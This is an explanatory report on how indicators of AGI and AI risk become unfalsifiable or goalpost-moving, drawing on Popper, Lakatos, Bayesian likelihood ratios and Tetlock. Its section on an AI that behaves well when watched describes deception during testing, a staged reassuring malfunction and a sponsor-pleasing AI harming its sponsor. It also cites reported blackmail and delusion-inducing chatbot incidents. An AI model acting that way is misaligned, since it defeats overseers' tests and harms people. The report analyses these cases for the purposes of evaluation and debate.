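# Unfalsifiable and goalpost-moving indicators of AGI and AI risk

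## What an indicator is and how one can fail

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, though people dispute the exact meaning. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on a new model with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman left users to decide whether the model met the definition. No stated test could therefore show his remark right or wrong. Optimists, sceptics and people who warn of catastrophe all point to signs that AGI or serious danger from AI is near or far off. Many of those signs have the same defect as Brockman's remark, because nothing that could happen would count against them.

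### The terms

An indicator is something observable that people use to judge how near AGI or an AI danger is. The word has a history in military intelligence. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), written by a longtime US intelligence analyst, defines an indicator as a step that an adversary should or may take before a war, and an indication as information that the adversary is actually taking it. For example, "calls up reservists" is an indicator on a list of possible steps, and a report that reservists are leaving home is an indication. Writers on AI rarely use separate words for the two, so in this report an indicator "fires" when somebody observes the event or level it describes.

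A signpost is an indicator that people expect to see if a particular scenario is unfolding or a particular hypothesis is true. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that planners who had assumed a long wait for AGI should revise that assumption if either of two signposts appears: AI systems can complete software projects that take several weeks on their own, or AI has substantially automated more than 50 percent of AI research.

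A milestone is an achievement that somebody names in advance as a sign of general intelligence or of progress towards it. In 22 transcripts of the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants discussed milestones or evidence that would considerably change their views. Coding ability came up most often, eight times. One participant wanted to see 10,000 lines of entirely correct code. Another suggested watching for a system that gives AI researchers a tenfold uplift.

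A forecast is a claim about the future, usually with a date and often with a probability. It resolves when people can judge it true or false under rules stated beforehand, called resolution criteria. These specify what counts as yes or no, the deadline, and who decides.

### Concept, prediction, indicator

AGI is a concept that describes a kind of system, much as "recession" describes a state of an economy. A concept can be vague or useless but it can't be false, so being unfalsifiable is not a flaw in the concept itself. "AGI will exist by the end of 2030" is a prediction that uses the concept, and it can turn out false once somebody defines AGI. An indicator is an observation that somebody offers as evidence for the prediction, and it can be wrong even when the prediction is right. The observation may occur in many scenarios where AGI is still decades away, or AGI may arrive without it.

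Conflating different definitions of AGI makes an indicator hard to interpret. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. An indicator "for AGI" that doesn't specify which milestone it concerns could be on schedule for the first and 69 years early for the second. Better definitions would not end the disagreement, though. Sarma and colleagues also found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when the definition is held constant.

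An older case shows an indicator with no prediction attached. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarised an essay that proposed "canaries" for AGI, named after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. The canaries were machines that formulate their own learning problems, fully autonomous driving, and conversation systems that can answer complex queries. Such conversation systems are now ordinary products, so at least one of the proposed signs has appeared. According to the summary, the canaries were meant to help people judge when to start paying attention to the risk. They came with no prediction of what would follow or by when, so the appearance of one doesn't prove anyone right or wrong.

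### Falsifiability

The philosopher Karl Popper made famous the idea that a claim should be open to refutation. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1957) traced the idea to Vienna in 1919 and his work with the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained human behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper told Adler about a child who did not seem to fit the theory. Adler easily explained the case without having seen the child, and attributed his confidence to "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now count this case as further experience.

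The joke's point is that Adler had read each earlier case in the light of his theory and then counted it as support, so the thousand cases showed only that the theory could be applied to them. It could be applied to any case. Popper imagined a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, both men suffer from feelings of inferiority. The first needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue. Popper came to think that this universal fit, which admirers saw as the theory's great strength, was its weakness.

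Popper's contrasting example was Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that light from a star near the edge of the sun would bend, making the star appear slightly farther from the sun. Arthur Eddington's expedition took photographs during the 1919 eclipse that could check this. If they had shown no shift, they would have refuted the theory. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. Popper also noted that, on one assumption about light, the older physics already predicted about half of this shift. The exact figure was therefore a good test of Einstein's theory, while a prediction only that starlight would bend near the sun would have been a poor one.

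Whether a claim is falsifiable does not determine whether it is true or worthwhile. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives Popper's example of Copernicus's sun-centred system, which at first made no predictions that could fail, though later astronomers worked out how to test it. An unfalsifiable claim about AI may also be true, but events cannot support it until it can be tested.

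The same article explains that "Unicorns exist" can never be refuted, because failing to find one here leaves open that there is one elsewhere. The undated claim "AGI will arrive" has the same form, since a single case would prove it but no amount of waiting can disprove it. For "AGI will never arrive", the reverse is true. Adding a date makes it possible to test either claim. "AGI will exist by the end of 2030" will have come true or failed on 1 January 2031, provided people can agree on whether a given system is AGI.

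Popper held that the criteria for refuting a theory must be set before it is tested, and that no test finishes by itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, a test stops when the research community decides to accept some plain statement of fact. Popper compared this decision to a jury's verdict, which is reached under clear rules and settles the matter for practical purposes, but can still be overturned by a later court. Forecasts are resolved in much the same way, so a forecast isn't really open to testing unless it has rules for resolving it and someone to apply them.

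### The likelihood ratio

Most claims about AI come with probabilities, so strict refutation is too demanding a test for them. If someone gives AGI a 70 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and it doesn't arrive, the forecast isn't refuted, because events with a 30 percent chance happen fairly often. The problem isn't specific to AI. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that a hypothesis is as hard to falsify conclusively as it is to verify, and argued for asking how far the evidence supports it.

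This gives a weaker but workable standard, in which an observation supports one hypothesis over its rival to the extent that it is more likely under the first. The likelihood ratio measures this.

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(observation, if the rival is true)

To use it, put the starting belief in the form of odds, meaning the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it isn't. Then

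odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose an analyst gives a 20 percent chance that AGI, under some written definition, will exist by the end of 2030. The odds are 1 to 4. The analyst picks an indicator: an audit at a leading laboratory will find, by a stated date, that AI does more than half of the research work there. The analyst puts the chance of that finding at 60 percent if AGI is coming by 2030 and at 20 percent if it is not. (All these numbers are invented for the illustration.)

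| Result of the audit | Chance if AGI comes by 2030 | Chance if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than half | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| Half or less | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1/2 | 1 to 8 | 11% |

People tend to leave out the second row. If an indicator's firing would raise someone's confidence, its failure to fire must lower it, by an amount that the probabilities determine. Before the audit, the analyst should expect the indicator to fire with probability 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 28 percent. The average of the analyst's two possible confidence levels after the audit, weighted by how likely each result is, is exactly the 20 percent the analyst started with.

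Popper's two examples fit this scheme. The older physics made Einstein's full shift very unlikely, so observing it gave a large ratio. Adler's theory could accommodate the drowning and the rescue equally well and favoured neither, so neither could distinguish it from a rival. The ratio was therefore 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. Popper would have rejected this probabilistic reading, because he held that surviving a severe test is no evidence that a theory is true. But critics such as Wesley Salmon asked why, in that case, anyone should rely on tested theories to predict the future. People watch AI indicators to judge what is coming, so the probabilistic reading suits that purpose better.

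Intelligence analysts use a version of it without the algebra. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter that Richards Heuer wrote for the CIA, tells them to draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and to judge how much each item helps show which hypothesis is likelier. Heuer calls this "diagnosticity", and analysts are to delete evidence that lacks it, however striking it looks.

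### No past cases to learn from

In warning intelligence, figures like the 60 percent and the 20 percent come partly from history. Grabo lists three sources for an indicator list: logic and long precedent, knowledge of the adversary's military doctrine, and the adversary's behaviour in a recent war or crisis, which is especially valuable. After Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, analysts reviewed the preparations and refined their lists. Some of the units had mobilised and moved to the border in early May, more than three months before the invasion, which is one reason analysts grew wary of sorting signs into early and late ones. Grabo adds that analysts learn less from a crisis that subsides than from one that ends in war, because doubt remains about which of the preparations were real.

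No AI catastrophe of the kind people fear has happened, and the disputing parties have not agreed that AGI has arrived. So nobody can count how often a given sign was followed by the event and how often it was followed by nothing. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts against which forecasters could check their calibration among the field's main weaknesses. Indicators therefore have to be judged mostly by logic, along with whatever carries over from smaller advances and smaller accidents.

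So the likelihoods are commitments made by whoever proposes the indicator, and outsiders can judge the indicator only by those commitments. The analyst with the audit has said publicly, in advance, that a negative result will lower their confidence by nine percentage points. Others can dispute the figures and offer their own. Someone who says only that "AI is doing more and more of the research" hasn't said what result would lower their confidence, or by how much.

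A fair reply is that some signs are hard to see, so their absence means little. Grabo warns that even a major crisis may involve only a small fraction of the actions on an indicator list, and that intelligence services will observe a smaller fraction still. The same could be true of AI. Two of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* mentioned companies keeping models internal for a competitive edge, in which case a milestone could pass without outsiders knowing. This is a good reason to say in advance that the signs will probably be absent whether or not the prediction is right, and to accept that their absence will then be weak evidence for either side. Someone who gives this reason only after the expected signs fail to appear gives up nothing by doing so.

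### Two opposite errors

Indicators can go wrong in two ways. One is that every outcome is taken as confirmation. Popper called it a soothsayer's trick to predict so vaguely that the prediction can hardly fail, and he said much the same of the Marxist who found confirmation on every page of the newspaper, including in what it left out. Someone makes this error if they take each AI accident as proof of danger and each quiet year as proof that the machines are hiding their abilities. Someone else makes it if they take each successful product as proof that AGI is close and each disappointing one as the pause before a leap. Both treat the odds as rising whether or not the indicator fires, which is impossible by the arithmetic above.

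The opposite error is to never let a sign count as confirmation. Grabo saw it among military analysts. Once a war had begun, they nearly always read a massive build-up of forces correctly, but before a war, a surprising number offered other explanations for the same kind of build-up, "sometimes quite implausible or illogical". In AI, people make this error when they stop counting a milestone as evidence once a machine reaches it. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) describes how the field responded to programs that beat people at chess and Go, and later to chatbots, by redrawing the boundary between machine and human to keep the two apart. Some of that redrawing may have been sound, since people do learn from a result that a test measured less than they had thought. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to distinguish such learning from an ad hoc rescue, a change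 that saves a claim but predicts nothing new. Someone who would have called a chess victory strong evidence before it happened, but calls it no evidence afterward, should explain what changed.

Sceptics and enthusiasts can both make either error, since a sceptic can explain away every success and an enthusiast every failure. Commercial incentives have also reversed. Musser writes that the field used to move the boundary to keep machines out, but the leading AI companies have lately been trying to collapse it.

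## What makes an indicator unfalsifiable

Brockman's remark about the "AGI era" came with no test. Most unfalsifiable indicators look more rigorous. Their faults are in the wording, the arrangements for checking them, or how people interpret the result, and one indicator can have several of these faults.

### Faults in the wording

A claim with no deadline can always come true later. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI made with anything like today's methods would kill every human. When readers of the online magazine The Argument discussed a review of the book, one participant who took the danger seriously remarked that the book avoids saying when this would happen. That is defensible, because the claim is about what would follow if somebody built such a system, but it means that nobody can use the claim to judge whether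 the danger is near. Another reader noted that Yudkowsky had bet the economist Bryan Caplan that humanity would be extinct by 2030, and asked whether human survival past that date would count against the theory or just move the timeline. The bet determines only who pays, so Yudkowsky would have to say separately how losing it would affect the theory.

A sceptic's denial can have the same problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* quotes a commenter, Eugene Norman, who writes that narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks) may not lead to superintelligence, then adds, "In fact it won't." Norman's reason is that algorithms do not become self-aware. Only an actual superintelligence could refute the denial, and Norman names no earlier evidence that would weaken it.

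Optimists often claim improvement without saying how much. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, write in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that language models became "dramatically more controllable" between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They give no unit of controllability and don't say how large an increase would have to be to count as dramatic. One of the readers in The Argument predicted that the next generation of models would be "way better" on various benchmarks yet "way short of superintelligence", which would fit almost any result.

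Some predictions use words so vague that they fit any outcome. "AI will transform medicine" could describe a better appointment system or a cure for cancer, and "soon" can mean next year or within a lifetime. Bender (2026), a linguist and critic of the industry, writes that even "artificial intelligence" is hard to define because people keep reusing the term for different things.

"Warning shot" is a more troublesome case, because people say they will start or stop worrying depending on whether one occurs. *Preparing for a warning shot* defines it as a public display of misalignment (an AI acting against its makers' intentions) that does not threaten humanity's existence. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study with the much stricter standard of escalating incidents that kill 100,000 people or do more than $10 billion of damage. Gwern, in *What Is an 'AI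 Warning Shot'?*, argues that the term is circular in practice, because people who demand a warning shot will call an event one only if it convinces them.

Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023, was a warning shot by the first definition and far from one by the second. In the usage Gwern describes, it was a warning shot to those it frightened and a funny, easily patched bug to everyone else. So depending on the definition, the prediction "there will be warning shots before any catastrophe" has already come true, has not come true, or never can.

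The strict definition at least let people commit to a definite answer. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* reports that the sceptics in the study said incidents on that scale would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.10 percent to 0.25 percent. That implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, and anyone who thinks the true ratio is higher can dispute that figure.

### Faults in the checking

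An indicator can be clearly defined and still depend on something that nobody outside a company can observe. One of the two signposts in the RAND study, the automation of more than half of AI research, has this problem. So does the computing power used for training, which companies have withheld from the people who grade published scenarios. Hints from insiders are a poor substitute. One participant in The Argument's discussion observed that people who know a laboratory's unreleased results tend to think its next model is extremely good, even when the model makes little impression on release.

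Other indicators have no named judge. Brockman left the verdict to hundreds of millions of users, who have no common rule for reaching one. Readers of The Argument also lacked a common rule, and they judged the same products differently. One held that progress since GPT-4 had mostly been "hacky scaffolding" that made models look good on narrow benchmarks, apart from gains on some mathematical and programming tasks. Another called OpenAI's o3 model a massive and general jump in real-world ability. If either had forecast "a major advance within two years", nobody could have determined whether it came true.

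An indicator that was falsifiable when it was written can also become unfalsifiable, with no change to its wording, if its test disappears before the deadline. For example, one forecasting question about AGI relies partly on the standard of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that no longer takes place.

### Reading both outcomes as confirmation

The last fault can spoil even a dated, measured and refereed indicator. Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates it with a 1631 account of witch trials by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. The courts treated a bad life as proof of guilt, and a good life as proof too, because witches supposedly try to appear virtuous. Anyone who followed a single trial heard only one of these arguments, and it might have sounded sensible, but Spee had seen enough trials to know that both led to the same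 verdict.

People who follow AI mostly see a single trial, with only the outcome that occurred. Gwern compares how people treat AI incidents to a common argument about the Cold War, that each near miss is reassuring because no city was destroyed. Someone who argues this way about AI, and who would also have been reassured by a year without incidents, reached their conclusion before seeing the evidence.

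Suppose an analyst gives fast and slow progress towards AGI a 50 percent chance each (all numbers in this example are invented). The analyst watches two indicators. The vague one is "AI will make impressive advances next year". The specific one is "by the end of next year, an independent tester will report that an AI system has finished eight of these ten software projects", with a list of projects that each take a skilled team a month.

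| Sign | Chance under fast progress | Chance under slow progress | Belief in fast progress if the sign fires | Belief if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vague | 0.90 | 0.85 | 51% | 40% |
| Sharp | 0.40 | 0.05 | 89% | 39% |

The 89 percent is the chance that progress is fast and the sharp sign fires (0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20) divided by the total chance that the sign fires (0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225). The 39 percent comes from the same calculation using the chances that the sign does not fire (0.30 ÷ 0.775).

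As with the audit, confidence in fast progress has to fall when an expected sign does not appear. The sign has a chance *a* of appearing if progress is fast and a chance *b* if progress is slow. If *a* is greater than *b*, the sign is less likely to be absent under fast progress (1 − *a*) than under slow progress (1 − *b*), so its absence is evidence for slow progress.

If the vague sign failed, the analyst's estimate would fall to 40 percent, almost as far as if the sharp sign failed. This follows from the rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* that a high chance of weak support must be balanced by a low chance of strong counterevidence. The vague sign should fail one time in eight. But nobody has said what makes an advance "impressive", so the analyst need never record a failure, the only outcome that could have taught the analyst much.

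The analyst's belief changes on average by 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (*a* − *b*) in either direction, where *p* is the starting belief. That gives 2.5 percentage points for the vague sign and 17.5 for the sharp one. Even if ten vague signs fired and were independent, the analyst would reach only 64 percent. In practice they are seldom independent, because one year of steady progress sets off all ten.

### An AI that behaves well when watched

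The hardest case for this way of thinking is the claim that a dangerous AI would behave well for as long as people could still stop it, so its good behaviour should reassure nobody. Bostrom (2014), in a book extract published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, calls the moment when such a system changes its conduct the "treacherous turn". In Bostrom's story, years of experience with driverless vehicles and military robots teach everyone that smarter machines are safer. Researchers then test a new general AI in a closed environment, get excellent results and let it out. The argument rests on four premises:

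1. An AI can be highly intelligent and have goals that conflict with human welfare.
2. Such an AI can work out that people are testing it, and what they will do with the results.
3. It can achieve more of its goals by behaving well until nobody can stop it.
4. It is skilled enough to keep this up through every test.

An AI with harmless goals would pass the tests too, so a pass tells the testers little about which kind they have.

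In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher compares Bostrom's argument about AI to one in the philosophy of religion. Some philosophers argue that suffering which seems pointless probably is pointless, and that a good God would not allow it. Sceptical theists reply that humans know too little about God's possible reasons to conclude that the suffering is pointless. Bostrom similarly argues that we can't conclude that an AI is benevolent just because it seems so. Danaher, who sympathises with people who worry about AI, finds it unclear whether any amount of testing would satisfy Bostrom. This reading is supported by a passage in which Bostrom suggests that an AI might malfunction in some reassuring way and let its makers shut it down, so that they would place more trust in the next system, which would have similar goals. If good and bad behaviour both fit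 the hypothesis, no laboratory result could count against it.

The four premises on their own do not go that far. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a deceptive AI passes a watched test with probability 0.95 and a harmless one with probability 0.99. A pass multiplies the odds of deception by only 0.96, while a failure multiplies them by 5. Repeating the test adds little, since an AI that can hide its deception once can probably do so again. A pass is therefore weak evidence of safety, and someone who believes the AI is deceptive must become slightly less confident after seeing one. The hypothesis remains testable because other observations would better distinguish a deceptive AI from a harmless one.

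One of them concerns the fourth premise. Skill at deception presumably develops gradually, so weaker systems should try it and get caught. *Preparing for a warning shot* gives reasons to expect this. Companies replace their models often, so a model that expects to lose its present goals has reason to act early, and abilities are so uneven that a model may overestimate its chances. On this view, a long series of increasingly capable systems that made no clumsy attempts would count against the hypothesis. Someone who expects deception to appear suddenly, already skilled, predicts no such attempts and should say so beforehand. It would also help to write down what an attempt would look like, because, as Gwern warns, early ones will seem amateurish or even adorable.

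Testers can also test the second premise by comparing how a system behaves when it has reason to think people are watching and when it doesn't. A consistent difference would be strong evidence that the system is behaving strategically. Finding no difference would be reassuring only if the system couldn't tell the two situations apart, which is hard to arrange. In *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, the pseudonymous S.K. thinks that leading models can probably tell when they are being tested, and that future ones will be able to tell whether they could survive on their own. A model that can tell it wouldn't survive has no reason to try anything. Researchers could measure how well their tests work by training a system to hide a known goal and counting how often testers find it, which would replace the invented 0.95 with a measured figure.

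None of this would catch every case. Bostrom also describes an AI whose goal is to please its sponsor. At first it gives helpful answers and makes money because those are the best ways it has to do so. Later it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Before then it hides nothing, so a search for deceit would correctly find none. Testers would have to ask what the system would do with options it does not yet have.

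### The dispute over "unfalsifiable doom"

Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding an unfalsifiable theory. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they ask for predictions about earlier systems and call a theory that makes none "functionally unfalsifiable". The thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is still falsifiable in the strict sense, because a superintelligence that left humanity unharmed would refute it. But that test would come too late to help anyone decide whether to build one.

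Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret the good behaviour of today's models. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a chatbot's assurances of friendliness are very weak evidence about its inner state, because its makers trained it until it gave them. This amounts to a likelihood ratio close to 1. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would apply to a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office, since the gift is compatible with a plot to poison everyone. They argue that such a plot is implausible without specific evidence for it.

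They are right that the mere possibility of something doesn't tell us how probable it is. But people dismiss the poisoning theory because they have long experience of colleagues and cookies, and nobody has any experience of AI systems powerful enough to take over. Danaher notes that Bostrom's doubt is about machines that could deceive us for much longer, and more effectively, than a human friend could. The analogy assumes that the two cases are alike, which is the point in dispute.

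Barnett and colleagues also say that Yudkowsky and Soares interpret everything after the fact. According to the essay, the two failed to foresee language models, or how easily companies would make them friendly, and then maintained that their theories had always allowed for both. This is the essay's most damaging criticism, because a theory that always turns out to have allowed for the result was never at risk of being proved wrong. But the criticism does not apply to every part of the case. Bostrom published the argument that good behaviour under test proves little in 2014, well before there were any well-behaved chatbots.

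The two sides interpret the same incidents in opposite ways. Yudkowsky and Soares list six, including a Claude model resorting to blackmail, xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots drawing users into delusion. They say these incidents fit a theory of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that the behaviour is human, since Hitler and blackmailers were human too. The human-drives theory is at least as hard to refute, because people have done nearly everything, so nearly any misconduct can be called human. S.K. points to several models' fixation on spirals, which might distinguish the two theories, and adds that human drives would be little comfort, given what people did under the Nazis. Neither side had published a list beforehand of what would count as alien.

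In their essay, Barnett and colleagues complain that the theory of Yudkowsky and Soares makes no predictions, but they also say that it would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch one doing so. If so, the theory does make a prediction, and it is failing. The two complaints are consistent only if Yudkowsky and Soares drop the prediction whenever somebody tests it. S.K. denies that the theory predicts such plots at this stage, because no existing model could carry one out.

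Defenders also reply more generally that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, people can predict that a strong chess program will beat an amateur without being able to predict its moves. Critics respond that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also say where it will appear in the sky next month. Both examples are sound, but the chess prediction is supported by the many games that programs have already won against people. AI catastrophe has no such track record, so it is fair to ask for earlier predictions that can be checked along the way.

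Another objection, from an exchange about the post *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, is that when someone rules out one route to disaster, believers propose a new one. A critic of the post replies that some writers do set out the argument as a chain of explicit premises, and that evidence could change the probability of a claim even if nobody can refute it. Proposing many routes is not a flaw in itself, since a building can burn down in many ways. But believers who accept that a route has been ruled out should lower their total probability of disaster by whatever that route contributed, unless they have independent reason to think the other routes are more likely than they had assumed.

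The claim that AI will be fine often has the same defect. Barnett and colleagues expect people to make AI safe as they did cars and planes, by releasing versions, observing problems and correcting them. On this view, if a company patches a problem, the method is working, and if no problem appears, the system is safe. Their essay gives no number of failed patches or size of accident that would show the method failing. It does make one somewhat testable claim, that the most plausible risks are those with precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and gaming the training reward. A serious harm of a wholly new kind would count against that claim.

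### Untested, not yet due, or only uncertain

Critics sometimes call a claim "unfalsifiable" when it has a different problem or none. The claim that a newly released model behaves the same whether or not it thinks people are watching is untested until somebody compares its behavior in the two situations. Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan is not yet due. At the end of 2026 it has about three years left, so nobody can call it lost, though each year that passes without the predicted event leaves less time for it to happen.

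A forecast can also be uncertain without being evasive. Someone who gives a 30 percent chance to a well-defined event has made a claim that people can check against the outcome and against that person's other forecasts. The philosopher of science John Norton objects in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* to using falsifiability as a quick way to separate good claims from bad, because evidence supports claims in ways too complicated for a single test. His caution applies to the faults described here too, since a precise forecast with a deadline and a judge may still be a wild guess.

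## When revising a criterion is legitimate and when it is an excuse

When a precise forecast fails, its author can give up the belief behind it or keep the belief and revise another assumption the forecast relied on. Popper thought it was unscientific to protect a refuted theory by adding an assumption just for that purpose. Lakatos thought this was too strict because good scientists regularly protect their theories this way.

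### Lakatos's test

Newton's laws alone aren't enough to predict where a planet will appear tonight. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains, an astronomer has to add the positions, masses and speeds of the bodies involved. If the planet turns up in the wrong place, it follows only that at least one of the laws or added assumptions is false. Lakatos called the central claims the "hard core" and the additions "auxiliary hypotheses". Scientists usually keep the core and adjust the additions, which produces a series of theories that Lakatos called a research programme.

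Beliefs about AI have the same structure. "Larger language models will lead to AGI" predicts nothing until somebody adds assumptions about how fast companies will build them and which test will show the result. "Language models don't understand anything" also needs an added assumption, such as that nobody could do a particular task without understanding.

For Lakatos, a programme is progressive if each new version predicts something that neither the old version nor any rival would lead people to expect, and some of those predictions come true. A programme is degenerating if its new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing. Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism, which had predicted that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised society, but it came in Russia. He admired the boldness of the early predictions but objected that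 Marxists explained the Russian revolution, and each later surprise, only after it had happened.

### Neptune and Vulcan

In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. Some of them kept the theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. As gus1365199 recounts in *Summits and Goalposts*, they calculated where the planet should be, and Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune.

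Mercury's orbit also deviated from Newton's theory. The point where the planet passes closest to the sun was shifting slightly faster than the theory predicted. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier, who had made the calculation that Galle used, again proposed unseen matter, perhaps a planet, this time between Mercury and the sun. Astronomers named the hypothetical planet Vulcan and searched for it for decades. Several people reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm a sighting. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's motion without an extra planet, using a new theory of gravitation.

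The two rescues had the same form and the same author, so nobody could have told the good one from the bad one by form alone. Both met Lakatos's first condition, because each predicted something new that astronomers could look for. Vulcan failed only the second, which took years of searching to establish. Proposing Vulcan was therefore a legitimate revision that turned out to be wrong. It would have become an excuse if its supporters had responded to each failed search by claiming that the planet was a little smaller or better hidden.

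Some explanations that rescue a claim from contrary evidence can't be tested for a very long time. If the Earth moves around the sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, but nobody detected this shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus. Until then, his defenders could reply that the stars were too far away for the shift to show, and they were right. A claim that today's tests are too crude to detect a dangerous AI might likewise be true but untestable for now.

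Lakatos treated his verdicts as provisional because a degenerating programme can recover. He also thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory while Mercury's orbit remained unexplained. One anomaly is a poor reason to abandon a theory that keeps making successful predictions elsewhere.

### How experts defend failed forecasts

Lakatos was describing communities over decades, while the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied what individual experts do when they turn out to be wrong. He published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The study covered 284 experts and 28,000 forecasts, according to the summary of Tetlock's talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007). Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes a typical question, in which an expert divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening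 its position at the next election.

Tetlock placed the experts on a scale from "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, to "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes forecast better. Tetlock also compared how much experts changed their minds after a result with how much they should have, given the probabilities they had stated beforehand. LeCompte reports in *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, that after a failed forecast, foxes made 59 percent of the required change and hedgehogs only 19 percent. Some hedgehogs became more confident. After a successful forecast, foxes made 60 percent of the required change and hedgehogs 80 percent.

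For example, an expert might be 80 percent confident in a theory that gives an event a 90 percent chance, while the rival theory gives it 30 percent. The expert's figures then imply a 78 percent chance of the event.

| Who is updating | Confidence if the event happens | Confidence if it does not | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone following the odds rule exactly | 92% | 36% | none |
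| Fox | 87% | 54% | +0.1 points |
| Hedgehog | 90% | 72% | +5.9 points |

The fox updates too little whichever way the evidence points, so the errors nearly cancel. The hedgehog can expect, before anything has happened, to end up about six points more confident. Spee saw a more extreme form of this in the witch trials, where every kind of evidence led towards the same verdict.

LeCompte lists seven defences that experts used to protect the beliefs behind a failed forecast. The AI examples below are invented, and the last column suggests what would make each defence fair.

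| Defence | AI example | What would make it fair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The test was flawed, for instance because the conditions were not met | "I said AGI by 2027 if spending on chips kept growing, and it slowed." | The forecaster stated the condition beforehand. |
| An outside shock intervened | "Progress would have stalled, but governments poured in money." | Evidence shows that the shock made the difference. |
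| It almost happened | "The AI would have shut down the power grid if an engineer hadn't noticed." | The forecaster accepts near misses from rivals too. |
| Off on timing | "The AI bubble will burst, just later than I said." | The forecaster gives a new date and says what a second miss would mean. |
| The future is unpredictable | "Nobody can forecast technology." | The forecaster stops making confident forecasts. |
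| It was the right mistake | "The model proved harmless, but it was safer to warn people." | The forecaster had called the warning a precaution and given a modest probability. |
| Bad luck | "I said 90 percent, and the other 10 percent came up." | About nine in ten of the forecaster's other 90 percent forecasts come true. |

Any of these defences can be true, but the experts' one-sided use of them is suspicious. According to Collins, experts commonly said that their own near misses shouldn't count against them, but almost none said the same for a rival who had predicted something that didn't happen. Hedgehogs relied on the defences more than foxes did, especially after serious mistakes. Giving partial credit for near misses, as Tetlock tried, narrowed the gap between the two groups, but LeCompte reports that only implausibly large adjustments closed it.

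Belonging to a like-minded group may make the habit worse. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock said that hedgehogs typically belong to political or theoretical movements whose members help them come up with excuses. There are such movements on every side of the AI debate. But Tetlock's subjects were forecasting politics and economics, so the exact percentages may not carry over to AI.

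"Off on timing" is probably the hardest of the seven to judge in AI, where many disputes are about dates. The scenario AI 2027, for example, gave dates that have since been revised. If the new date is definite, the forecaster again risks being wrong. But if someone postpones AGI, or the collapse of the AI industry, by two years every two years, the claim is never tested.

### Changing what a word means

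A person can also save a prediction by redefining a word in it. Lakatos studied this in mathematics, using Euler's conjecture that for any polyhedron (a solid with flat faces), the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals two. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

A defender of Euler's formula for polyhedra can say that a hollow cube is not a proper polyhedron. If the defender excludes every counterexample this way, all that remains is the claim that the formula holds for the solids it holds for. Claims about AI can also become true by definition. No machine will ever be intelligent if intelligence means whatever machines can't do yet, and AGI has already arrived if the term means whatever the best current model does.

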